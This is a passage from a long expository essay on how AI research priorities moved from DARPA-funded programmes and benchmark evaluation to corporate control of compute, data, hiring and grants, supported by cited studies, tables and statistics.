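The programme committed about 60 percent of its funds to industry, a larger share than earlier big AI programmes had. According to the National Research Council, more than 20 of the programme's 30 prime contractors for software and AI were established defence companies. Federal AI funding grew quickly in these years, according to the council's tables.

| Federal AI funding, $ million | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
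|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44.1 | 63.1 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
| Applied research | 61.5 | 94.0 | 170.5 | 171.5 | 188.0 |
| Total | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252.0 | 257.0 | 274.0 |
| Applied share | 58% | 60% | 68% | 67% | 69% |
| Applied share without Strategic Computing | 22% | 33% | 40% | 48% | 46% |
| DARPA's basic research | 21.6 | 34.1 | 41.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| DARPA's applied research | 56.0 | 78.0 | 138.0 | 135.5 | 151.0 |

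Counting all of Strategic Computing as applied research overstates the applied share. But that share also more than doubled outside the programme, so labelling alone doesn't explain the move towards applications.

Funding for basic AI research nearly doubled, before adjusting for inflation, even as applied research grew. More than half of the increase in basic research came from civilian agencies, whose basic AI funding rose from $12 million to $35 million. DARPA supplied three quarters of the increase in applied research. In 1988 it cut its own basic research by $8 million while adding $15.5 million to applied work. A researcher with no interest in military applications thus had more places to seek funding in 1988 than in 1984, but DARPA was becoming a less likely source.

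### Expert systems and the machines that ran them

DARPA planned for expert systems to do the reasoning in all three applications, as Fikes and Garvey (2020) explain in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist and wrote rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". The engineer then ran the rules on test cases, traced the chain of rules behind each mistake and asked the specialist what to change.

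Feigenbaum's group at Stanford found a way to reuse much of this work. Its program MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, kept its medical rules separate from the software that applied them. The group removed the rules, leaving a "shell" into which others could load rules about another subject. Strategic Computing paid for better shells, including ones that could explain their conclusions and keep a growing set of rules consistent.

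Companies had reason to be interested. John McDermott at Carnegie Mellon had designed XCON for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) to translate customers' orders into configurations that the factory could build. The first release contained 480 rules, written in a language that others had developed with DARPA money. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

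The boom also created a market for LISP machines, workstations with processors designed to run LISP, the main AI language, efficiently. Their makers included Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (Phillips, 1999, *If It Works, It's Not AI*). Contractors on the pilot's associate used LISP machines. In 1983 DARPA approved $6 million for Texas Instruments to put a LISP processor on a single chip, provided that the company spent as much on software.

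Expert systems could have outlived the LISP machines, because shells also ran on cheaper workstations from Sun Microsystems and others, but customers found the rules hard to maintain. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Companies that had bought the software to replace scarce experts had to hire scarce specialists to maintain it. McCarthy called the systems "brittle" because a small change in knowledge or practice could make one useless. MYCIN's developers identified a deeper weakness in programs made only of uniform rules, which do not distinguish causes from chance associations.

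At the field's main American conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which Strategic Computing collapsed, the start-ups failed and nobody could get money for AI. Much of this later came true. DARPA's leaders let the programme fade and moved their computing money towards high-performance machines for problems such as weather modelling.

DARPA was only partly responsible for this, since private investors were just as enthusiastic and customers discovered the maintenance costs for themselves. But because DARPA had planned three applications around expert systems, its projects were likely to run into the same difficulties at the same time. Expert systems survived in a smaller role. The National Research Council cites an estimate of more than 12,000 stand-alone systems in use in the late 1990s, and software companies sold similar rule-based programs as "business logic".

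### A speech programme without an agreed exam

Speech recognition went more smoothly than the rest of Strategic Computing's AI work, partly thanks to an earlier failure at DARPA. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, then head of IPTO, started the Speech Understanding Research programme at $3 million a year for five years, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers, including Newell and Licklider, recommended 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people.

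Five years later Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, HARPY and HEARSAY-I, and the contractor Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated a third. SRI had built a fourth with the System Development Corporation, but nobody ever tested it. HARPY came closest to the programme's goals and may have exceeded them. The programme had the final exam that Heilmeier wanted from every project, but its managers had never settled in detail how to test the systems, so the participants disagreed about whether it had succeeded. DARPA did not fund the second five years that Roberts had intended.

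The method that eventually prevailed came partly from this programme. At Carnegie Mellon, James and Janet Baker relied on probabilities, such as how often two or three particular words follow one another in English, and ignored most of what their colleagues were trying to teach computers about grammar and context. Their DRAGON program used *hidden Markov models*, which estimate the most likely sequence of words behind a sequence of sounds.

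IBM was working along similar lines under Frederick Jelinek, who joked that his system improved each time he fired a linguist. Haigh writes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that the group's largest collection of sentences came from 100 million words of legal documents, which IBM had put into machine-readable form to fight antitrust cases. By 1984 IBM's system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe needed all night to process each sentence. IBM did not call this work AI. The company and a few other groups kept the statistical approach going while DARPA was funding little speech research.

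### Marking speech by the word

When DARPA returned to large-scale speech research in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance. The National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, helped run evaluations every year. Groups that DARPA did not fund could also enter, and AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI did.

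The usual measure for this task is *word error rate*. A program lines up the computer's transcript with a correct one and counts wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and extra words (insertions).

Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words spoken

If a speaker says 100 words and the computer makes 8 substitutions, 4 deletions and 3 insertions, the word error rate is (8 + 4 + 3) ÷ 100, or 15 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent because the computer can insert any number of extra words.

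This arrangement is a *scored evaluation*, also called the common task method. A test of this kind is a *benchmark*. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists its usual parts today as a problem, a shared dataset split between training and testing, a measure and a public ranking. The paper credits DARPA with the authority and money to make the method standard in AI.

Scoring each system with a single number makes good methods easy to recognise, so they spread quickly. If two groups use the same data and one makes 12 errors where the other makes 15, the difference probably lies in the method. A manager can see that without understanding either system, and the losing group has a year to copy what worked. The National Research Council found that every participant rapidly adopted the most successful techniques, which then moved quickly into products.

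Judging research by the same number can deprive other methods of support. Suppose an established method makes 15 errors per 100 words, and a few months of adjustment bring it down to 14. A new approach might start at 25 and need five years to reach 10. A group that must show progress every year will adjust the old method, even if everyone suspects the new one is better. For this reason, the council warned that the evaluations may have narrowed the range of approaches.

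The score also reflects only what its designers chose to count. Under word error rate, omitting "not" counts the same as omitting "the". The slowness of IBM's overnight transcription would not have affected its score. A low error rate also does not show whether a computer has understood a sentence, and understanding had been an aim of the 1971 programme.

### How the method spread through language research

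The change reached researchers who work on written language somewhat later. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers. The older ones remembered "patient money" from DARPA, with no required deliverables, and a community small enough that everyone knew each other. They judged a system then by watching a demonstration and asking whether any machine had done that before.

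Many of them dated the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s, after the 1993 release of the Penn Treebank, a collection of text with its grammar marked. One credited Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001, with making yearly measurements a condition of funding. To test a project's usefulness, Tether also often required one of the armed services to budget for its later stages before DARPA would support it.

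The interviewees disagreed sharply about the results. Some regretted the loss of funding for ideas that did not score well immediately, and blamed it for the neglect of neural networks until 2011. Others said that benchmarks brought people together and helped the field abandon elegant methods that worked badly. By the time of the interviews, nearly all found benchmarks increasingly insufficient. One complained that the typical paper had to gain "another 2%" to have its score printed in bold in a results table.

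These are memories from a small group, mostly at North American institutions. Everyone in it had published at least three papers in the field, so people who left early because their ideas scored badly could not take part. The sample is therefore more likely to understate than exaggerate the harm to unpopular approaches.

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, offer a broader explanation based on interviews, archives and computational analysis. In most sciences, they write, evaluation is "organic", meaning that researchers decide over years, through peer review, citation and use, whether a finding is accurate, significant, simple or worth building on. Early AI worked this way, but its rival camps agreed on so little that the process settled few questions. Benchmarks are "formal" evaluation, in which a central body picks one or two qualities and measures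 them. From the late 1980s, benchmarks let AI researchers set aside their theoretical disputes and compete on accuracy.

Koch and Peterson conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress after, and largely because, researchers gave outsiders control over their goals. This finding is hard to reconcile with Licklider's view that science needs freedom from immediate demands. They also find a drawback, which they call a monoculture. By the 2010s the field had concentrated on building ever larger *deep learning* models, which are neural networks with many layers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises their evidence on the methods that faded after about 2014, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks. Adding data and computing power raised neural networks' accuracy fairly dependably but helped these other methods less.

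The older methods were largely less accurate on the tested tasks, which may be enough to explain why they faded. But accuracy scores don't measure whether a person can follow a method's reasoning, which a Bayesian network makes possible by representing explicitly how one belief depends on another. Koch and Peterson themselves attribute much of deep learning's success to large datasets and better hardware. Benchmarks made that success visible and discouraged work on alternatives, but deep learning would have achieved much less without the hardware.

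The history of neural networks also shows that a benchmark can help an unfashionable idea gain acceptance once it works well. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a set of interviews, the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls the stigma around deep learning before its success on ImageNet, the image-recognition test that a Toronto network won in 2012. He thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without a result on a test that everyone understood. But a benchmark does little for a method that still needs ten years of support, and neural networks had spent those years mostly outside the leading AI laboratories.

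### From government tests to company research

Scored evaluation spread beyond DARPA's contracts because it was easy to copy. In the late 1980s, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a graduate student named David Aha put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. ImageNet's organisers ran their competition from 2010 to 2017. The method no longer needed a funder to enforce it. A DARPA contractor could lose a grant over a poor score, but other researchers could also have a paper rejected, since reviewers had come to expect an improvement on the last score.

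Companies had taken part in the government's speech evaluations, and from about 2012 they became the strongest competitors on many public benchmarks. Koch and Peterson argue that large technology companies began to replace government as the main outside influence on the field by investing heavily in bigger models and datasets. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes the resulting standard of progress as the best accuracy yet achieved on commercial tasks. Companies wanted progress on problems that interested their customers, such as search and translation, whereas DARPA had paid for tests on military problems such as speech in a command centre.

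Gururaja and colleagues measured how far language research came to depend on one company's product. In 2021, 46.7 percent of the papers in the field's main archive cited the paper on BERT, a language model from Google. Only two other papers had ever passed 20 percent in a single year, though citing a model is not the same as using it. One interviewee remembered when everyone knew that Google's system was better and nobody had to match it, whereas reviewers now expected researchers to do so.

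Company researchers did not necessarily trust the tests. One told the interviewers that most academic benchmarks "are not real tasks". Models also reached the limits of newer benchmarks within a few years or even months, whereas researchers had spent about 20 years improving scores on labelling parts of speech. *Position* (2026), an argument for judging machine-learning research by its ideas, adds that rankings can depend on which test set the organisers chose, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported gain. A small lead on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method is better, though it may still be enough to publish a paper.

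### What the Pentagon asks researchers to propose

DARPA officials sometimes tried to move away from the benchmark-based system they had helped to build. In a 2010 call for proposals on a "smart camera" that could recognise actions, they criticised computer vision for relying on statistics from benchmark datasets and asked for a machine that could also reason about what it saw. Widder and colleagues give this example in their study of *solicitations*, the published calls in which a funder states the problems it wants solved.

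The three researchers started with 46,175 documents from the federal government's public grants database. They kept only the Defense Department's PDFs, which left 7,187 documents from 2007 to 2023. They used software to search the collection, sort it by topic and find calls that the department reissued from year to year, then read selected documents closely.

They found that officials often attach a military purpose to work they label as basic research. An Army call for studies of laser-based remote sensing mentions that the results could help aim artillery. Another offers basic research money for networks of battlefield devices, with the possibility of further funding for applied work. Such calls don't force physicists to think about artillery, but applicants compete for the money, and those who can describe a military benefit have reason to expect a better chance. The money matters to universities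 such as Carnegie Mellon, which got 42 percent of its research funding from the Defense Department in 2023.

In a second device, which the study calls "one small problem", officials praise a technique and then point out the obstacle to using it in war. Game theory is promising, for example, but it describes "emotionless geniuses" rather than ordinary people. Programs that learn by trial and error have mastered chess and Go, but may not work on practical problems. A funding call written this way rewards researchers for continuing with a familiar technique and directs them to the part the military needs.

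Priorities could also change while a topic's name stayed the same. In one fellowship programme, the 2016 call for neuroscience research included devices to help people recover from brain injuries. In later years, the same topic covered devices to connect soldiers with AI systems, and officials asked for brain research that might inspire new AI.

Researchers also influenced officials, whose calls for proposals tended to include new techniques shortly after academics had made them popular. Officials were slower to accept deep learning. In 2017 and 2018, while companies were investing heavily in it, officials wrote of its "crippling fragility", and several calls barred applicants from using it. Some military calls therefore offered money for alternatives to the method that dominated the benchmarks. Officials' attitude softened only around 2020.

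Widder and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate a pattern, and they did not count how often it occurs or examine the grants that the department awarded. Calls record what officials hoped to buy, and a proposal can present existing plans in a funder's language, as ARPA's staff once did for Feigenbaum. To find out whether a call changed anyone's research, someone would have to compare the winners' work before and after the award with the work of similar applicants who were turned down.

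## How control of computing, data and hiring moved research choices to companies

A company can change what scientists study just by owning what they need for the most promising work, without publishing a call for proposals. ARPA also paid for scarce computers, but it let universities run them. Technology companies keep control of most of their computers and the data, and they increasingly employ the researchers.

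Suppose a doctoral student has an idea for training language models with less data. Reviewers will ask whether it works on models as large as the ones people use, because some abilities and faults appear only at that size. The student's department has a few dozen suitable chips, and a convincing test would take thousands. The student can join a company that has enough chips, study a model that a company has already released, or pick a question that needs less computing. Each choice is reasonable, and nobody orders the student to make it. But when most students in a field face the same choice, companies end up doing most of the work on large models, and other researchers have to compare their work with the companies' results.

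Access to large computers matters in AI research because neural networks have improved fairly dependably with more data and computing. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Moore's law, the usual rule of thumb for progress in chips, has a doubling time of about two years. Over a decade, six-month doubling multiplies the compute required by about a million, while better chips provide a factor of only 32. Developers have to make up the remaining factor of more than 30,000 mostly by buying more chips and running them for longer.

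OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to work without needing to make a financial return. In 2019 it set up a capped-profit company because it needed investors' money to spend much more on compute and staff.

### Who owns the chips

The private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. The total power of government and university computing clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, while that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold.

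Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on such companies for their computing. Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI* puts OpenAI's capacity at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. That is roughly a tenth of the world total. These figures show who could run very large experiments but, as the title suggests, greatly overstate how much computing goes into frontier research.

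University researchers have been short of computing power. In Canada, academic demand for graphics chips on the national research computing platform rose 25-fold in about a decade from 2013, and the platform could recently meet only a fifth of it. Besiroglu and colleagues looked at the hardware that researchers reported in papers for the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference. On average, teams with company authors used equipment about five times as powerful as other teams did. Many company teams used much the same machines as academics, but about 30 percent of company teams had better equipment than the best academic groups.

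Universities would need more than chips to train large models. The work has to be spread over many processors and the run repaired when some of them fail. This takes specialised engineers, whereas doctoral students in machine learning usually work alone or in small teams. Companies also collect far more data through their business than any university can. In 2020, for example, people sent about 100 billion messages a day on WhatsApp, which Meta owns.

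Public budgets for AI are small compared with corporate ones. American government agencies outside defence spent $1.5 billion on AI in 2021. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone in 2019.

### Where new researchers go

In 2004, 21 percent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to work for companies. By 2020, almost 70 percent did. Companies also recruited AI professors, and by the late 2010s were hiring about eight times as many a year as in 2006. When a professor leaves, the university loses a research programme and someone who can train students.

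The share of new PhDs in the United States and Canada who take company jobs has since fallen. It peaked at 77 percent in 2022 and dropped to 65 percent in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field.

Companies hired 280 of these graduates in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while the number who took academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI regards this as a challenge to the idea of a "brain drain", and it is evidence against the claim that universities are emptying. But the figures don't show which graduates went where, or whether the new academics can afford to work on large models.

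### Companies build the models and universities write the papers

According to Epoch AI data used by Stanford HAI, companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025. Universities produced one by themselves and worked with companies on five more. Epoch AI's staff judge which models are notable, based on whether they advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are heavily cited. This probably favours well-known developers, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

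| Measure | Earlier | Around 2020 | Most recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New North American AI PhDs taking company jobs | 21% (2004) | 70% (2020) | 65% (2024) |
| Private share of AI computing capacity | 40% (2019) | – | 80% (2025) |
| Leading models built by companies | 11% of the ten largest (2010) | 96% of the ten largest (2021) | 92% of notable models (2025) |
| Time that companies, alone or with universities, held the best score on major benchmarks | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (from 2020) | – |
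| Papers from companies | 22% at leading conferences (2000) | 38% at leading conferences (2020) | 11% of all AI papers (2024) |

The 2024 figure in the last row covers a far larger and less selective body of work than the conference figures, which count any paper with at least one company author. The difference between them therefore does not show a decline.

Universities still produce most AI papers, with 68 percent of the total in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Among each year's 100 most-cited papers, the number from companies fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. This drop may not mean that companies are doing less important research, because the count excludes papers they wrote with universities. Google contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024. Companies may also be publishing less of their best work, and recent papers are still accumulating citations.

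These figures support a more optimistic view, in which the two sectors complement each other. Companies build expensive systems, while universities produce most of the papers and train the next researchers. Companies also give away tools that academics use every day, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which most people use to write neural networks. Besiroglu and colleagues think the sectors also complement each other in criticizing models, because companies can watch how a model behaves with millions of users and academics can examine it without a stake in its success.

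The argument has some merit, but it is weaker in AI than in sciences where universities do the basic research and companies apply it later. In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. This was basic science, and companies put it into products almost at once. A company that decides which large models to build therefore also chooses much of the basic research. Academics can contribute a great deal by studying those models, but only after someone has built them.

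### What academics gave up as costs rose

Besiroglu and colleagues examined about 650 notable models and identified the quarter that used the most computing for their time. Academic laboratories built around 65 percent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up only of company researchers accounted for 81 percent of them.

The gap was widest for models that learn from huge amounts of unlabelled text or images. In 2022, developers released 23 models with more than a billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Companies built 16 on their own, and universities built one on their own. The largest such model from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, which analyses proteins. Even with access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, its developers used less than 1 percent of the compute used for the largest company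 model.

To see whether academics were leaving expensive topics, the same researchers studied about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest areas of machine learning. They counted words in the abstracts that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU", "billion" and "large-scale". A 10 percent rise in these words in an area was associated with a 1.7 percent fall in the share of papers from purely academic teams. The fall was larger in language research, at 2.8 percent for language modelling and 2.2 percent for machine translation.

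The word list is crude, since it also includes "size", "months" and "costs". Rising costs may have driven academics out, but the correlation could also arise if companies entered areas they found profitable and brought big computers with them. The academic share could also have fallen while the number of academic papers grew. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if cost were part of the reason.

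Many academics who stayed in language research turned to models that companies had already trained. At NeurIPS, the number of papers that studied or built on BERT, Google's language model, rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, nearly 3 percent of the conference's papers. People began to call this work "BERTology". It was useful and cheap compared with training a new model, but it also meant that Google's 2018 choices about how to design and train one model set the research subject for many groups with no connection to the company.

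Prominent company papers on language often dealt with engineering problems such as saving memory, keeping a long training run stable and dividing a model among processors. Besiroglu and colleagues found little on these problems in the leading academic papers. An academic who has never been able to train a very large model has had little chance to learn what goes wrong in training one.

### Has the whole field become narrower?

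In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) measured the range of topics in AI papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post their work without waiting for a journal. They downloaded all of the roughly 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020. They found the AI papers by starting with arXiv's AI categories and then searching the rest for papers with similar vocabulary. Software grouped words that tend to occur together into topics, and more than 550 topics remained after the researchers removed those that were too general or too hard to interpret.

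They used three measures of diversity:

- *Balance* is how evenly papers divide among the topics.
- *Weitzman diversity* adds up how different the topics are from one another, regardless of how many papers each one has.
- *Rao–Stirling diversity* takes account of both.

The third measure adds up, for every pair of topics, their shares of the research multiplied by the distance between them. Topics are far apart if they rarely appear in the same paper.

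Rao–Stirling diversity = sum over all pairs of (share of topic A × share of topic B × distance between A and B)

If a field has two topics at a distance of 0.8 and each has half the papers, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.2. If one topic grows to 90 percent of the papers, the score drops to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.072. Weitzman diversity would not change, because both topics still exist.

Measured by balance and Rao–Stirling diversity, AI research became more diverse after 2012 but stopped doing so around 2017, even though the number of papers was growing very fast. Weitzman diversity levelled off earlier on most versions of the measure. Klinger and colleagues got broadly the same results when they repeated the analysis with a different way of finding AI papers, different topic software and an equal number of papers from each year. "Narrowing" is a slightly strong word for what they found,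 because diversity stalled and began to fall only on some versions of the measures.

The researchers also compared papers with and without a company author, drawing repeated samples of 1,000 from each group. The company papers were less diverse on all three measures. But when they compared 188 individual organisations and allowed for how much each published, the difference became much less certain. By my reading, only five of the 18 estimates are statistically significant at conventional levels. All five suggest that company research is narrower.

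The organisations with the narrowest research included MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and Berkeley, as well as Google and Microsoft. ARPA had favoured MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford in the 1960s, and all four universities now collaborate heavily with companies. Company influence could explain their narrow focus, but so could a shared preference for the most competitive problems.

The next table shows which subjects were more common in papers with a company author, and which were becoming more or less common in AI research as a whole.

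| Subject | Relatively more common in | Share of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Company papers | Grew quickly |
| Language | Company papers | Grew quickly |
| Search and recommendation, including advertising | Company papers | Grew |
| Symbolic methods | Other papers | Fell |
| Statistical learning outside deep learning | Other papers | Fell slightly from the mid-2010s |
| Health, education, law and ethics | Other papers | Grew |

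Within these broad subjects, companies surprisingly did relatively more work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, and academics did relatively more on self-driving vehicles. Among the subjects that companies neglected, research on the social side of AI gained ground, while research on symbolic methods declined.

Companies took part in a minority of AI papers, so their choices could have reshaped the field only if others followed. Citations suggest that others did. Company papers averaged 26 citations, compared with 14 for the rest. After Klinger and colleagues allowed for year, topic and number of institutions, company papers still received about twice as many. In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020), Hagendorff and Meding also found that company papers received significantly more citations.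 A citation can reflect a company's fame, a bigger experiment or a better idea, so these figures measure attention more than influence.

### What influential papers value

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined how researchers explain why their work matters. It covered 100 of the most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, and marked every sentence that presented some quality of the work as desirable.

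Performance, usually meaning accuracy on a benchmark, appeared as a value in 96 percent of the papers. Generalisation came next at 89 percent, and efficiency appeared in 84 percent. The papers mostly presented efficiency as a way to handle larger models or datasets, rather than as a way to let people with little money use a method. None of the papers mentioned justice or autonomy. Sixty-eight percent did not mention any need in society, and only two papers mentioned possible harm.

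Between the two periods, the share of papers with a company author rose from 24 to 55 percent, and the share with an author from a large technology company rose from 13 to 47 percent.

These findings do not show that companies gave the field its values, because the study does not compare the values in company papers with those in others, or the earlier papers with the later ones. Scored evaluations had rewarded accuracy long before companies led the field. The lack of discussion of harm is partly due to when the papers were written, since NeurIPS did not require statements on the broader impact of research until 2020. Birhane and colleagues also argue that the dominant values concentrate power, which is more persuasive for some values than for others. Work that assumes huge datasets favours those who have them, but a preference for accuracy can be as useful to a hospital as to an advertiser.

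### Company money or a better method?

Deep learning would probably have displaced many older methods regardless of who funded the research. A university team had already shown the method's advantage in the 2012 ImageNet contest. State-backed laboratories in China have also trained large models, although they do not depend on customers as American companies do. The decline of symbolic methods is therefore weak evidence that companies redirected AI research.

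The choice of applications is better evidence. Deep learning can pick out both tumours in scans and products that someone might buy, so its technical success does not explain why company papers dealt more with advertising and academic papers more with medical images. Customers are the obvious explanation, but companies may also have trouble getting patients' records, which hospitals control.

Timing also complicates the story, because diversity was rising in the years just after 2012, when companies were already investing heavily in deep learning. A new method can open up many subjects before it displaces other methods. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive, and suggest following researchers who move from universities to companies to see whether their topics change. They also concede that some of the diversity in universities may have little value if it persists only because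 academics lack the skills or equipment for newer methods.

Deep learning's success and corporate investment in it also reinforced each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Companies paid for more chips and better software because deep learning worked, and these made it work better. Economists have long worried that such a process can commit an industry to one design too early, because no single firm gains enough from continuing to develop the alternatives. Klinger and colleagues mention nuclear power, where early military demand favoured a reactor design less suited to civilian use. Nobody yet knows whether deep learning is a similar case. There is considerably stronger evidence that company money affected the choice of applications and the scale of experiments than that it led researchers to the wrong method.

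### Open models and falling prices

Outsiders can recover some of their freedom through *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the parameters. An academic can run, inspect and modify such a model, and repeat an experiment on it, without asking the developer. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. A four-month delay hardly matters for many research questions.

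The cost of computation on graphics chips also fell by more than 99 percent between 2006 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI, so a researcher can now repeat an old experiment for a small fraction of its original price.

But companies have also used cheaper chips to train larger models, so the compute used to train new frontier models has kept rising. Access to a finished model is also of limited use for some questions. Finding out why a model developed a certain behavior during training, for example, may require training several versions with one change in each, which costs far more than prompting a finished model.

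Some experiments require a model's training code and data as well as its published parameters. Stanford HAI reports that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for only four. The most common form of release, used for 45 of the 95, let outsiders send requests to a model over the internet while it stayed on company computers.

Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has about one-ninetieth as many parameters as Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and its developers relied on careful selection of data rather than quantity. Stanford HAI still considers the two models comparable on several benchmarks. That makes Olmo a good subject for researchers studying training, but they would need access to larger models to find out whether their results hold at the frontier.

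## How companies influence academic work and decide what is published

Besides models to study, technology companies give academics grants, part-time jobs, co-authors and money for conferences, all of which can influence research outside the company. They have more power over their own employees, because they can block a paper's publication.

### Grants and gifts

A company grant usually pays for a project that a professor has described in advance, while a gift leaves the professor freer to decide how to spend it. In both cases the company chooses who gets the money, so a professor who hopes for more funding next year has a reason to avoid questions the company would dislike, even if nobody asks them to.

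Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, used websites and CVs to check whether 267 computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies. They then widened the search to include any financial tie, such as a doctoral fellowship, an internship or consulting work.

| | All computer science professors | Professors working on AI | Professors with a recent paper on AI ethics |
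|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 267 | 135 | 49 |
| Company grant or award, among those with known funding | 52% | 58% | 58% |
| Company grant or award, among everyone | 29% | 36% | 39% |
| Any financial tie, among those with known ties | 84% | 88% | 97% |
| Any financial tie, among everyone | 47% | 56% | 65% |

The percentages for professors whose funding is known are probably too high, because one listed award was enough to count a professor as funded, while only a reasonably full CV could show that a professor had none. The percentages for all professors are safer to use as minimums, since they count every unclassified professor as having no company money.

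Abdalla and Abdalla emphasise that 58 percent of ethics researchers had received company grants. But the rate was the same among AI professors in general, so these figures are little evidence that companies singled out their potential critics. The survey also counted ties from any stage of a career and did not test whether anyone's research changed.

Interviews provide more direct evidence of change. *A study of industry influence in the field of AI research* (Berman, Williams and Cohen, 2024) draws on interviews with 90 academics in six university networks with "AI" in their branding, two each in the United States, Britain and Australia. Some had adjusted their research agendas to fit companies' interests, while others described their existing work in terms that companies would like. One humanities academic had seen colleagues rebrand themselves as AI ethics researchers because money for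 other work was disappearing.

Much of the pressure to work with companies came from governments and universities. National funders wanted research with "impact", which in practice often meant applied work with a partner outside the university, and an academic's promotion could depend on finding one. Several interviewees were less worried about companies' influence than about companies losing interest in them. Academics would therefore still have good reasons to seek company partners even if their university refused company grants.

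Berman and colleagues do not report how many people changed their research agendas. They recruited only from AI-branded networks, partly through referrals from other participants, so they would have missed academics who rejected the AI label.

### Shared staff, shared papers and sponsored conferences

A professor with a joint appointment works part of the week for a company. The professor gets a second salary and access to the company's computers and data, and the university keeps a teacher who might otherwise have left for industry, as many new PhDs do. The professor may also start to choose problems that suit the company's equipment and products, for students as well as for the company.

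The faculty of the Vector Institute, a research centre in Toronto, has included a Google vice president and the heads of AI research at Uber and Nvidia. Companies provide about a third of the institute's money and governments most of the rest. Abdalla and Abdalla criticise the institute for saying little about ethical problems that its funders cause, but concede that the funding may not be the reason. Mohamed Abdalla had received money from the institute and been an intern at Google, so such ties evidently don't stop everyone from criticising the companies.

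Academics who co-author papers with a company's employees get access to its engineers, data and computing power. The company also gets some control over the text, because its employees need permission to publish. In 2020 Reuters obtained documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some research and to consult its policy and public relations teams on sensitive topics. If the company asks for changes, a university co-author has to accept them, argue against them or publish without the colleague who works there.

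Companies that sponsor conferences pay part of the cost and gain visibility among people they might hire. At NeurIPS, at least two big technology companies had paid for the highest level of sponsorship every year since 2015. Company staff also helped run the programme. All but one of the NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019 had at least one organiser with a current or recent tie to these companies. The remaining workshop's speakers or organisers included AI chiefs from four large banks.

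Workshop organisers can influence which version of a problem people discuss. Google researchers organised a workshop on training models without gathering everyone's data in one place. Participants mostly discussed how to keep data from attackers and paid less attention to privacy as a human right. A technical meeting might have this focus anyway, and Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare the workshop with similar ones that companies did not help organise.

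Even FAccT, a conference on the social effects of technology, took money from Google in each of its first three years. But sponsors do not necessarily control what a conference accepts. In 2021, FAccT published a paper even though Google had tried to keep its employees' names off it.

### What the acknowledgements show

Researchers normally thank their funders at the end of a paper. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used these acknowledgements to study 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The sample excludes NeurIPS because Scopus, the database they used, did not cover it. They collected 78,333 funder names from these papers and from other papers connected to them by citations, then checked the most frequent names by hand and used software to match the rest to known companies. This gave 3,136 company names, many of them variants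 of one another. Despite the paper's title, the list covers companies in general, not just the largest technology firms.

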